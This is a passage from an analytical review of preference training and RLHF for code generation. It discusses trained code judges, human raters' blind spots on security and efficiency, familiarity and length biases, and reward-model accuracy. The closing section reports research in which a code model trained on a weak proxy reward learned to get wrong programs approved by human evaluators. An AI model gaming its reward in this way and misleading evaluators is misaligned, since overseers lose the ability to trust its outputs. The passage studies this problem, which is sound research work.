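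*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) repeats the comparison on code, and the trained judge does clearly better. The researchers trained small models to label Java functions as correct or incorrect, using 19,484 functions that models had written for 504 tasks and that automatic tests had labelled. The table shows how often the chosen program passed when the judge, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Coder, chose from ten candidates. The other columns give the results of choosing by the generator's average log-probability and of choosing at random.

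| Model that wrote the candidates | Trained judge | Log-probability | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 44.7% | 33.6% | 32.4% |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 47.3% | 40.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 52.1% | 39.7% | 37.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 40.6% | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 42.4% |

Choosing by log-probability beat choosing at random every time, but by at most 3.2 percentage points. In the Qwen row, the log-probabilities came from the same model that was then trained as the judge, so the gain of about 12 points can't come from using a bigger judge model. Qwen2.5 Coder was already a specialist code model, so heavy training on code evidently doesn't remove the benefit of learning from failures.

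The study still doesn't overturn the older result. Unlike the Anthropic researchers, Crupi and colleagues did not fine-tune the log-probability baseline on correct solutions, but the judge had been trained on tasks from the same benchmarks. A fairer comparison would train the baseline on those tasks too. The study was also limited to five small generators and to Java.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with the same pairwise loss on programs that passed every test and programs that failed at least one. Given one correct and one incorrect program, the reward model scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. This is good evidence that a reward model can rank code by correctness, though the figure comes from the same kind of samples it was trained on and may be lower on other kinds. The study mainly compares the reward model with other reward models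 and with running tests, so it doesn't show how close an imitation model's log-probabilities would come to 87.9%.

### From passing tests to code quality

Askell and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they never tested whether preference training teaches models what good code is. One could predict that it would, because preference models do much better than imitation models on ranked tasks, and code quality seemed to them to be a continuum, and so something that can be ranked.

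The preference model in the experiment couldn't have learned much about quality beyond correctness. Each of its training pairs contained one passing program and one failing program, so no pair compared a clean working function with a messy working one. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), which trains models to rank code by its test results, also explicitly excludes comparisons between programs with identical results, because running them gives no reason to prefer either.

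Training on correctness might still teach a model something about code quality. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that, among programs that passed a benchmark's limited tests, the incorrect ones were of lower quality than the correct ones, for every model and on every measure in the study. A ranker trained on correctness may therefore choose slightly cleaner code on average. But the joined SQL string would still count as a good example in every pair where the other program failed.

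The researchers' two explanations for their results lead to opposite predictions about code quality. If imitation did well because the models had already trained on so much Python, it should also do well on readability, since those same files contain many examples of readable code, and preference training would add little. If imitation did well because the labels were binary, preference training should have a large advantage when readability is graded on a scale. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its code task combined heavy exposure to Python with binary labels.

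The answer may also differ between properties of code. Conventional names and layout are common in public code, so the probabilities of a model trained to imitate that code are probably a fair guide to them. Those probabilities are a poor guide to security wherever programmers share an insecure habit, and a model can learn more from preference comparisons in those cases.

More recent work has replaced pass/fail rewards for code with graded ones, with small gains. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning but did not improve final performance. The models trained with graded and binary rewards solved nearly the same tasks. Zhu and colleagues counted programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as good examples. The resulting reward model was slightly worse at picking programs, with an average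 success rate of 42.4% against 42.9%, probably because some of its "good" examples contained bugs.

Neither result refutes the prediction about quality. A 70% threshold is still a binary label, only a less accurate one, and the share of tests passed measures how close a program comes to working, not how well it is written. But the results show that a scale with more steps than pass and fail helps only if those steps carry information that the binary label leaves out.

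A direct test would need pairs of working programs that reviewers had ranked for readability or security. The preference model would have to beat both an imitation model trained on the better program in each pair and one trained only on the very best programs. Other researchers have since built reward models for code quality, but in 2021 the evidence that preference models did better on ranked tasks came from tasks involving summaries, everyday events and how pleasant situations were.

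## Human-feedback training that contained almost no code

Askell and colleagues never used reinforcement learning on code, but Bai and colleagues, who included some of the same Anthropic researchers, did so soon afterwards as a side experiment in their work on chat assistants. They put models that had learned Python by imitation through full RLHF, then tested the programs the models wrote. The experiment therefore bears on the writing claim, but the feedback came from ordinary conversations, and almost none of it was about code.

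### Raters who were not judging code

The code models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned them on Python from GitHub, and they left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its reinforcement learning was unstable.

Crowdworkers gave the feedback by chatting with a model about anything they liked and choosing the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies. Both kinds of conversation together produced about 140,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues picked their regular raters mainly for the quality of their writing and conversation. They didn't ask the raters to test the models' programming ability, and thought that most had little coding expertise.

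Before learning from these comparisons, the reward models were trained on other comparisons, built from Reddit, Wikipedia and StackExchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier data may have contained a little code.

The weight of the KL penalty, β, was 0.001. The divergence from the starting model was typically below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward. At that β, if one output's reward were 2 higher than another's, the formula for the ideal result of RLHF would multiply the odds of the better output over the other by e²⁰⁰⁰. Training must have stopped long before that optimum, and how far the models moved probably depended much more on the length of training than on the penalty.

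### Results on HumanEval

As with Codex, the test was HumanEval, in which a model completes Python functions from their docstrings. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, so the best sampling settings may differ before and after training. The researchers therefore tried ten settings for the 52-billion-parameter models, combining five temperatures from 0 to 1 with two values of top-p. A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability, and a top-p of 1 allows every token. The researchers measured pass@k for seven values of k from 1 to 100 and kept each model's best result at each k. This stops the choice of settings from favouring one model, but picking the best result on the test problems inflates both models' scores.

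RLHF lowered pass@1 for the small models and raised it for the large ones. Bai and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers in the text, and they call the improvements modest.

The small models' losses show that preference training can make a model write worse code by default. Nearly all the comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model may have scored the smaller models' output inaccurately. Formatting may also explain part of the loss. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a feedback-trained chat model that scored almost zero on HumanEval, although people were about as satisfied with its coding answers as with those of other models. The model had added explanations that stopped its code from running.

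The large models produced working programs more often after RLHF, which supports the claim about writing code. But the raters had compared hardly any programs, so the models probably didn't improve by learning to prefer good code. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models became better at following instructions in general. A docstring is an instruction, and a model that follows it more closely will write the right function more often.

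At 52 billion parameters, RLHF improved the results at every k, including 100. If training had only made the model repeat its most common solutions more often, the original model should have caught up as k grew, because its samples were more varied. But the improvement doesn't prove that the model learned to solve new problems. If a correct solution goes from 1% of samples to 2%, pass@100 rises from 63% to 87%, even though the model could already write that solution. Researchers later disagreed about whether reinforcement learning usually keeps its advantage at large k.

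Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on the same family of conversational comparisons and got a similarly small effect. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised the model's average on two coding benchmarks from 30.7 to 45.1. Preference training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Bai and colleagues had used, raised it to 45.9, while using DPO instead on the same data lowered it to 44.2. Nearly all of the improvement over the base model therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitation.

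### Good and buggy examples in the prompt

A prompt did slightly better than RLHF. The researchers gave the original Python model a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by several short conversations that included a couple of coding examples. The prompt then introduced the function by claiming that the assistant had tested it and knew it was correct. No testing had taken place, but correct code is more likely to follow such a claim, just as it is more likely to follow a file full of correct functions.

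The prompted model beat the RLHF model at many values of k. The original model could therefore already write much of the better code, and a page of prompt text brought it out more effectively than RLHF did. With RLHF, though, the user doesn't need to supply the prompt. Bai and colleagues didn't test which part of the prompt helped, or report whether giving the RLHF model the same prompt would have improved the results further.

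They also repeated the Codex test with buggy code in the prompt. The RLHF models did no better than the models they were trained from, even after a search over temperature and top-p values. This counts against the writing claim for codebases that already contain bugs, where it would be most useful.

If RLHF had given correct code the same reward advantage everywhere, it should have helped after buggy code too, as it did in the example of careful and careless programmers. The lack of any benefit fits better with the models having learned to follow docstrings than to prefer correct code. But Bai and colleagues describe the test as brief and give no numbers for it, so they could have missed a small benefit.

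### New skills or a selection of old ones

The success of the prompt suggests that RLHF mostly selects from what a model can already do. Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses the model on a "sub-distribution of existing behaviors", and acknowledge that the question may be ill-defined. To make it more precise, they propose counting a change as selection as long as the reward rises linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

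Suppose training moves the model's probabilities a small distance ε from where they started. Nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward, so the reward should change in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero at the start, so near this minimum it grows in proportion to ε². The reward should therefore grow in proportion to √KL. If the plot of reward against √KL stays straight, the model is presumably still close to where it began. Bai and colleagues also note that best-of-n gives similar curves, though it only selects among samples the model has already produced.

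However, the marker fails in a simple case where the safer of the two ways of writing a database query scores 2 points higher. Reweighting outputs with the formula for the ideal result of RLHF never adds a new output, so every row below shows only selection. If the relation were linear, the last column would be constant for each starting share.

| Safer form before training | Safer form after training | Gain in average reward | √KL | Gain divided by √KL |
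|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 93% | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| One in a million | 10% | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| One in a million | 50% | 1.00 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The relation is close to linear when the safer form starts at 20%, but when it starts at one in a million, the reward curves upwards and the marker would wrongly indicate a new skill. The marker is therefore least reliable for good code that is rare in the corpus, which is the kind of code the argument for RLHF is about.

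Bai and colleagues had guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that √KL bounds the gain if extreme rewards are rare enough under the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain at the optimum rather than a square-root bound. The gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the starting model to the trained model and one in the other direction. In the table's second row, where β is 1, these are about 0.47 and 0.42, and their sum matches the gain of 0.90 apart from rounding.

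*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF adds no capability, because reweighting leaves an output with zero probability at zero. That follows from the formula, but language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is whether training ever samples the output. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use a command line, also suggests that training mainly selects among skills the model already has. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the low-level skills that a model already showed and changed how it combined them. The question may be hard to settle because a new combination of old skills could reasonably be called a new skill.

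For someone who wants good code by default, selection is enough, and it can also make a model's code better than the corpus average.

### Ranking good answers and better ones

Bai and colleagues also compared the average log-probability per token that each model gave to popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow. The gap in favour of the popular answers was wider after RLHF at every model size, and the researchers interpreted this as a better ability to tell good answers from bad.

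That reading may be too generous. Lowering the temperature can also widen the gap without necessarily changing which answer scores higher, and RLHF narrows a model's output in a similar way. The share of pairs in which the popular answer scored higher would be better evidence, but the published plots show only the average losses and the gap between them. The reward model may also have learned from StackExchange comparisons, and popularity is only a rough guide to code quality.

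The reward model's accuracy on conversations suggests another difficulty. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from three stages of the project, and the replies improved from each stage to the next.

| Source of the replies | Comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the rater |
|---|---|
| The original chat model | 74% |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 70% |
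| Models trained with RLHF | 67% |

Guessing would score 50%. The researchers say better replies are harder to rank because the differences are subtler, the training data contains fewer excellent replies, and two good replies tend to be close in quality. If people split 67 to 33 over two such replies, no reward model can agree with them more than 67% of the time, so low agreement on close pairs isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model.

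Whatever the cause, the training signal gets weaker. If every pair had the same reward gap, which is a simplification, 74% agreement would multiply the odds of the better output by 2.8 at β = 1, and 67% agreement would multiply them by 2. An excellent form that starts at a probability of 20% would reach 42% in the first case and 34% in the second.

If code behaves like conversation, which this experiment didn't test, preference training should be better at eliminating plainly bad programs than at turning good ones into very good ones. The reward's average accuracy would then not show how poorly it separates good programs from very good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training results depend more on the reward's accuracy among the best outputs than on its overall accuracy.

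Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons about once a week, using replies from their latest models. In a controlled experiment with the same number of comparisons, raters preferred the model whose training data included these better replies. The equivalent for code would be to compare good programs with better ones, using raters who can tell the difference.

### Code in later training

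The experiment dates from 2022, and developers no longer have to rely on conversational feedback carrying over to code. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, 21.9% of the samples are code. Specialists judged these samples, which cover 14 programming languages.

Developers also train models on tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with a separate coding stage that rewards a program only if it passes all the selected tests. This stage raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%. The developers used RLHF last, to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. They took the prompts from the dataset released by Bai and colleagues and scored the replies with an existing reward model. Training on the unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding, so they removed the defective examples before the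 final run.

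## What human raters can and cannot tell about code

Preference training on code depends on what people notice when they compare programs. A flaw that no rater notices can stay as common as it was before training. So the case for using RLHF on code needs evidence of how well programmers judge each property of a program.

### Developers judging pairs of programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured this with CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. For most pairs, an automatic check settles which program is better. In 660 pairs, one program passes a demanding set of tests and the other fails. In 352, one needs fewer processor instructions. In 207, a security analyser flags a vulnerability in one program and accepts the other, a repaired version. The researchers left out close calls and removed comments from all these pairs.

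Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. An undecided pair counted as half right. The shares of right, wrong and undecided pairs in the table follow from the published scores and their margins.

| Property | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Developers' score | Best model's score |
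|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 22.7% | 3.4% | 73.9% | 59.7% | 99.5% |

Liu and colleagues write that developers outperformed the best model by 23% on correctness and that the best model outperformed developers by 8.4% on efficiency. These are relative differences, equivalent to gaps of 16.0 and 6.3 percentage points. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but there is less reason to think developers have changed.

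The developers picked the slower program in a fifth of the efficiency pairs, and those labels would train a reward model to favor slower code. They rarely preferred the vulnerable program in the security pairs, but they saw no difference in three quarters of them. When they did choose, they were right 87% of the time.

The effect of those ties on training depends on how the model's developer handles them. Suppose raters' votes on the database query split as they did across the security pairs, with the safer form at 20% before training and β = 0.5. If undecided raters have to choose and do so at random, about 60% of votes go to the safer form and training raises its share to 35%. If the developer discards the ties, 87% of the remaining votes go to the safer form and its share rises to 92%. The 92% figure is optimistic because it assumes that some raters notice this particular flaw. If raters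 recognise some vulnerabilities almost always and others never, discarding ties does not help with the ones they never recognise.

The benchmark may exaggerate how poorly developers judge security. Its labels come from an analyser, and analysers flag some code that no attacker could exploit, so a developer who called two programs equally secure may sometimes have been right. The models' near-perfect score may also overstate their ability, because GPT-4o wrote every repair and a model could do well by recognising its style. Similarly, in the correctness pairs, the working program was always the human-written reference solution and the broken one always came from a model, so a judge could choose correctly by recognising which program a human wrote. Askell and colleagues had taken care to block this shortcut.

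In other respects, the test was easier than real preference training. The developers knew which property to judge, whereas a rater asked only which program is better may never think about security. They also spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each judgement (6.8 for correctness and about 9 for efficiency or security). At that speed, the 140,000 comparisons Bai and colleagues collected from conversations would take one developer about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Three judgements per pair cost an estimated $6.10 at California's minimum wage, and most programmers earn well above that wage.

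The developers' confidence would not have helped identify their bad judgements. None reported low confidence on any property, and they were "very" confident more often about security (19.2%) than about efficiency (11.3%), although they scored much lower on security.

The remaining 145 pairs in CodePrefBench were not labeled automatically. Liu and colleagues took 309 programming tasks, sampled eight solutions to each from the model DeepSeek V2, and kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers then chose the one they would use, or skipped the pair if neither was better. Raters in RLHF answer a question close to this one. Fewer than half of the tasks produced a pair without conflicting preferences, and the best model agreed with the developers on 71.7% of those pairs. Liu and colleagues note that both programs sometimes had real advantages, so the human choice was only one of several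 reasonable ones.

### A judge trained without human votes

A reward model can learn from sources other than human raters. Liu and colleagues used two such sources to train CodeFavor, a family of models to judge code. One was 20,641 pairs based on commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to a codebase. The code after a commit is usually better than the code before, so a project's history already contains a kind of preference data. A large model, Llama-3-70B, discarded trivial changes and rewrote the rest as pairs, each with a written criterion describing how the new version improved on the old.

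For the other source, a small model attempted about 50,000 programming tasks, and Llama-3-70B reviewed each attempt and revised those it judged inadequate. This gave another 41,595 pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to take an instruction, two programs and a criterion, and pick the program that better met the criterion.

One of these, based on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, rose from 51.4% to 58.8% on correctness, from 69.7% to 77.8% on efficiency and from 82.9% to 96.6% on security. All the CodeFavor models averaged higher across the three properties than the developers, who averaged 73.2%, but much of that lead comes from the developers' ties on security. On correctness, which is usually what a programmer needs first, every CodeFavor model scored more than 20 points below the developers.

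The results also show that a trained judge can be more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Llama-3-70B labelled the training pairs and scored 55.7% on correctness, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its labels scored 62.4%. This may be partly because commits contain the original programmers' decisions, and partly because training averages out random mistakes. If raters choose the better program 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated to anything in the code, a reward model with enough data will still learn the right ranking, although the reward gap will be small. Mistakes that most raters share don't average out, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

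### Votes cast with the program running

Reading code is a poor way to find out what it does, so letting raters run it is an obvious improvement. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website built for this. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs both programs in isolated environments. The user can click through the resulting web page or game, and edit and rerun the code, before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad". The site shows the results only when both programs have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage.

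Over five months, the site collected about 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Fifteen volunteers with programming experience also contributed, following written guidelines. Zhuo and colleagues kept the conversations in which the user made at least two requests and the code ran, which left 4,731 votes on ten models.

They then used the votes to build BigCodeReward, a benchmark for automatic judges. Each judge chose between the two programs or declared a tie, once seeing only the code and once also seeing the output, which could be text, error messages or a screenshot. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the human votes.

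| Judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen judges improved when they saw the output. The two that got worse were both versions of InternVL3, which suggests some models handle screenshots badly. The gains were especially large for diagrams, probably because a diagram's source code gives little idea of how it looks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, went from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams.

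All of this measures agreement with people who had watched the programs run. A judge that sees the same screen will agree with them more often, whether or not the code is better. Zhuo and colleagues also did not compare people's votes with and without execution, and they rely on earlier studies for the claim that people misjudge code they haven't run.

The votes seem fairly reliable as a record of preference. Two programmers with more than five years' experience relabelled 470 of the conversations, running every program and taking up to ten minutes over each comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The best automatic judge fell well short of these rates. Many of the disagreements were over pairs of programs that both worked but handled input or error messages differently.

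Raters whose votes are reliable can still miss whole properties of the code. Zhuo and colleagues recorded how people used the finished programs in 5,557 sessions, of which 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In one session, a user created a test event in an event planner, then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. A user can check whether a button works in half a minute, but can rarely find a slow algorithm or a query open to SQL injection in that time.

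The requests were also mostly for software that people can judge by eye. Web design made up 36.1% of them and games another 16.0%. Voters could separately judge aspects such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design, but Zhuo and colleagues don't name security among them. Raters who can run a program learn much more about what it does in ordinary use, but almost nothing more about how easily another programmer could change it.

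### A taste for the familiar

Raters may also have preferences that have nothing to do with quality. The one that matters most for the argument about RLHF is a preference for common text, because it would push the model back towards its corpus. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a simple model of this, under the name typicality bias. The reward for output y on prompt x is

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_base(y|x) + noise

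where r_true is how good the output really is, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The model uses the base model's probability as its measure of how familiar a text is.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

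However, replies matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Clear, fluent writing is often both more probable and more helpful, so α may partly reflect a preference for real quality. The same is true of code, where familiar idioms are easier for the next programmer to follow.

Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

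Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, the bias sharpens the base model's distribution, as a low sampling temperature does. When two outputs are equally good, the bias favours the more common one because it is more familiar.

In the query example, the joined string is four times as common as the parameterised query, so familiarity gives it an advantage of α log 4, or 0.79 when α = 0.57. If the parameterised query has an equal advantage in quality, the two cancel, the raters split evenly, and training changes nothing, whatever the value of β. The table shows this case and some others, all with β = 0.5.

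| Raters who would choose the parameterised query on quality alone | Raters who choose it when familiarity also counts | Its share after training, without the bias | Its share after training, with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 77% | 93% | 74% |
| 73% | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 69% | 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 62% | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 31% | 20% | 5% |

In the row that starts at 62%, most raters would choose the safer query if they judged on quality alone, but training still makes that query rarer than it was in the corpus. The bottom row shows raters who see no difference in security, as was usual for the developers in CodePrefBench. If these raters have to choose and pick the form they know, they will choose the safer query less than half the time.

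The bias is also stronger against rarer forms. A form that the base model writes 1% of the time starts with a handicap of 0.57 × log 99, or 2.6, enough to cancel the preference of raters who would otherwise choose it 93% of the time. The argument that preference training ignores frequency would then fail for good code that is rare in the corpus, which is the code it was meant to cover.

These figures assume that α applies to the log-probability of the whole output, which may not hold because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, and the answer containing the query is 40 tokens long, the handicap shrinks from 0.79 to 0.02, and the share of raters choosing the safer query falls by at most half a percentage point. So the table shows how a preference for familiar code could cancel a preference for quality, but not how strongly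 people who judge code prefer what is familiar.

The estimate from HelpSteer doesn't settle that either, since it doesn't separate programs from other text. The paper's main experiments are on creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic maths data. A direct test would check whether programmers prefer the more probable of two programs with the same test results and analyser findings. A developer who knew the size of the effect could subtract it from the reward.

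*Verbalized Sampling* offers a different remedy that needs no further training. The user asks the model for several answers, each with a probability, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Evidently the model could still give less typical answers after preference training, but they were harder to get. If that is also true of code, asking for five ways to write a query could produce the safer one, but someone would still have to recognise it.

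Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding about typicality but reports that outputs can also be more varied than the text they should resemble, depending on the model and the dataset.

### A taste for length

There is firmer evidence that reward models favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF-style methods on three sets of preferences: human raters' preferences between answers to general questions, votes on technical questions at StackExchange, and synthetic preferences about conversations.

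Training made the answers longer in every case. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On the general questions, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by 0.02 among answers of similar length, so only 2% of the improvement came from something other than length. That share was 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions.

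Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which rose as an answer approached a target length and fell beyond it. They used a panel of automatic judges to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Source of preferences | Judges who preferred the model trained on the learned reward | Judges who preferred the model trained on length alone |
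|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

The automatic judges may score long answers higher, which would inflate the results of both kinds of training. But length can't fully explain their scores. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model did worse than training with the length reward on general questions and conversations, even though the picked answers were longer on conversations. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents the model from padding its answers with repetition, so its longer answers have to be more descriptive.

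The raters preferred longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of their preferences on general questions. The reward model relied on length much more heavily. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most pairs, and that the pairs it learned confidently were largely those in which the longer answer won. Training therefore turned the raters' weak preference for length into the main thing it rewarded.

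The results on technical questions, the closest of the three to programming, give some grounds for optimism. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs of answers until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model on what remained. The final model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before reinforcement learning, and the automatic judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's answers 57% of the time. But on general questions the same step left the reward model barely better than chance, and on conversations the reward still rose with length.

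Kim, Oh and Lee report in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that reward models still often confuse length with quality. They generate extra training pairs designed to separate the two.

None of these studies measured length bias on programs. If the bias extends to code, a model would learn to write longer functions, with more comments, input checks and special cases. Some of these additions are good practice, but a reward for length doesn't distinguish a check that stops an attack from one that can never fail.

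### Experts and written criteria

The available measurements support only parts of a reasonable defense of RLHF. The defense is that these are faults of hurried, unguided raters, and that a developer can hire experts, let them run the code and tell them what to look for.

Raters need expertise in the particular property they are judging. The developers in CodePrefBench were experienced programmers, which helped them judge correctness because they could test the code by hand. Their experience helped them little with security, and Liu and colleagues conclude that generalists may lack the knowledge to judge it. Security specialists would presumably do better, but neither CodePrefBench nor BigCodeArena measured them separately.

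The evidence that written criteria help comes from models. When Liu and colleagues left the criterion blank, one CodeFavor model's accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. A general criterion that didn't name the property worked almost as well as the specific one. On correctness, one model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points without a criterion and the other's rose by 1.8. These models had always been given a criterion during training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. For people, the security results suggest that criteria can help only so much, because the developers were judging security specifically and still called most pairs equal.

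Removing comments may also help. When the researchers put the comments back into the programs, the same two judges became 3.9 and 6.2 points less accurate on correctness, perhaps because confident comments made faulty code look sound. The human raters never saw the versions with comments, so it is unknown whether comments would have made them less accurate too. In ordinary preference training, raters would see the comments, along with any explanation the model wrote around the code.

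Maintainability is the hardest property to check in this way. Liu and colleagues could compare the developers' judgments with tests, instruction counts and analysers, but no comparable tool measures which of two working programs will be easier to change next year. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute, since programmers who share a habit will also agree that it is readable. A better check would be to give both programs to other programmers, ask them to make the same change, and record how long it takes and how many bugs they introduce.

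## A training run in which approval rose and correctness did not

Raters will reward programs whose bugs they miss, so training on their judgements could produce more programs with such bugs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a code model on a stand-in for quick human checking, then asked people to judge its programs. People approved more of the programs after the training, but the number that worked barely increased.

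### The reward and the evaluators

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on reference solutions from APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems. They didn't have enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many of the fine-tuned model's samples passed it.

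This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts. The evaluators correlated only slightly more with each other, at 0.63, and less with the full set of tests, at 0.49. A reward model trained on their verdicts might therefore also have learned something closer to "passes the easy tests" than to "is correct".

The ten evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 people and dropped those who were careless or cheated during a trial. The evaluators had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and didn't know whether the model had written the program before or after reinforcement learning. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, so they had good reason to be careful.

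### Where the extra approvals went

After reinforcement learning, the evaluators approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of programs that passed every test barely increased. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

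Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, which implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. If correctness stays the same, approving one more correct program lowers the error rate, and approving one more wrong program raises it. Even if correctness had risen by 2 points, wrong programs would account for more than 13 points of the rise in approval.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training. With so few people, the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

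As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for passing all the tests, and had people judge the resulting programs on 160 of the same problems. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong programs rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. The model and the training method could therefore produce more correct code when the reward depended on passing every test.

### What two easy tests can teach

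A correct program passes every test, including the two simplest, so the two-test reward never scores a wrong program above a correct one. But it gives a wrong program that passes both tests the same score as a correct one, so the formula for the ideal result of RLHF leaves the odds between them unchanged. The table applies the formula to two invented problems, with β = 0.5.

| Program | Easy problem, before | Easy problem, after | Hard problem, before | Hard problem, after |
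|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 85% | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong, but passes the two simplest tests | 10% | 12% | 38% | 79% |
| Fails at least one of the two | 20% | 3% | 60% | 17% |

On the hard problem, the share of programs that earn the reward rises from 40% to 83%, but wrong programs account for almost all of the increase. A rater who relies on a couple of easy tests would see a large improvement. The same reward makes the model write correct programs noticeably more often on the easy problem.

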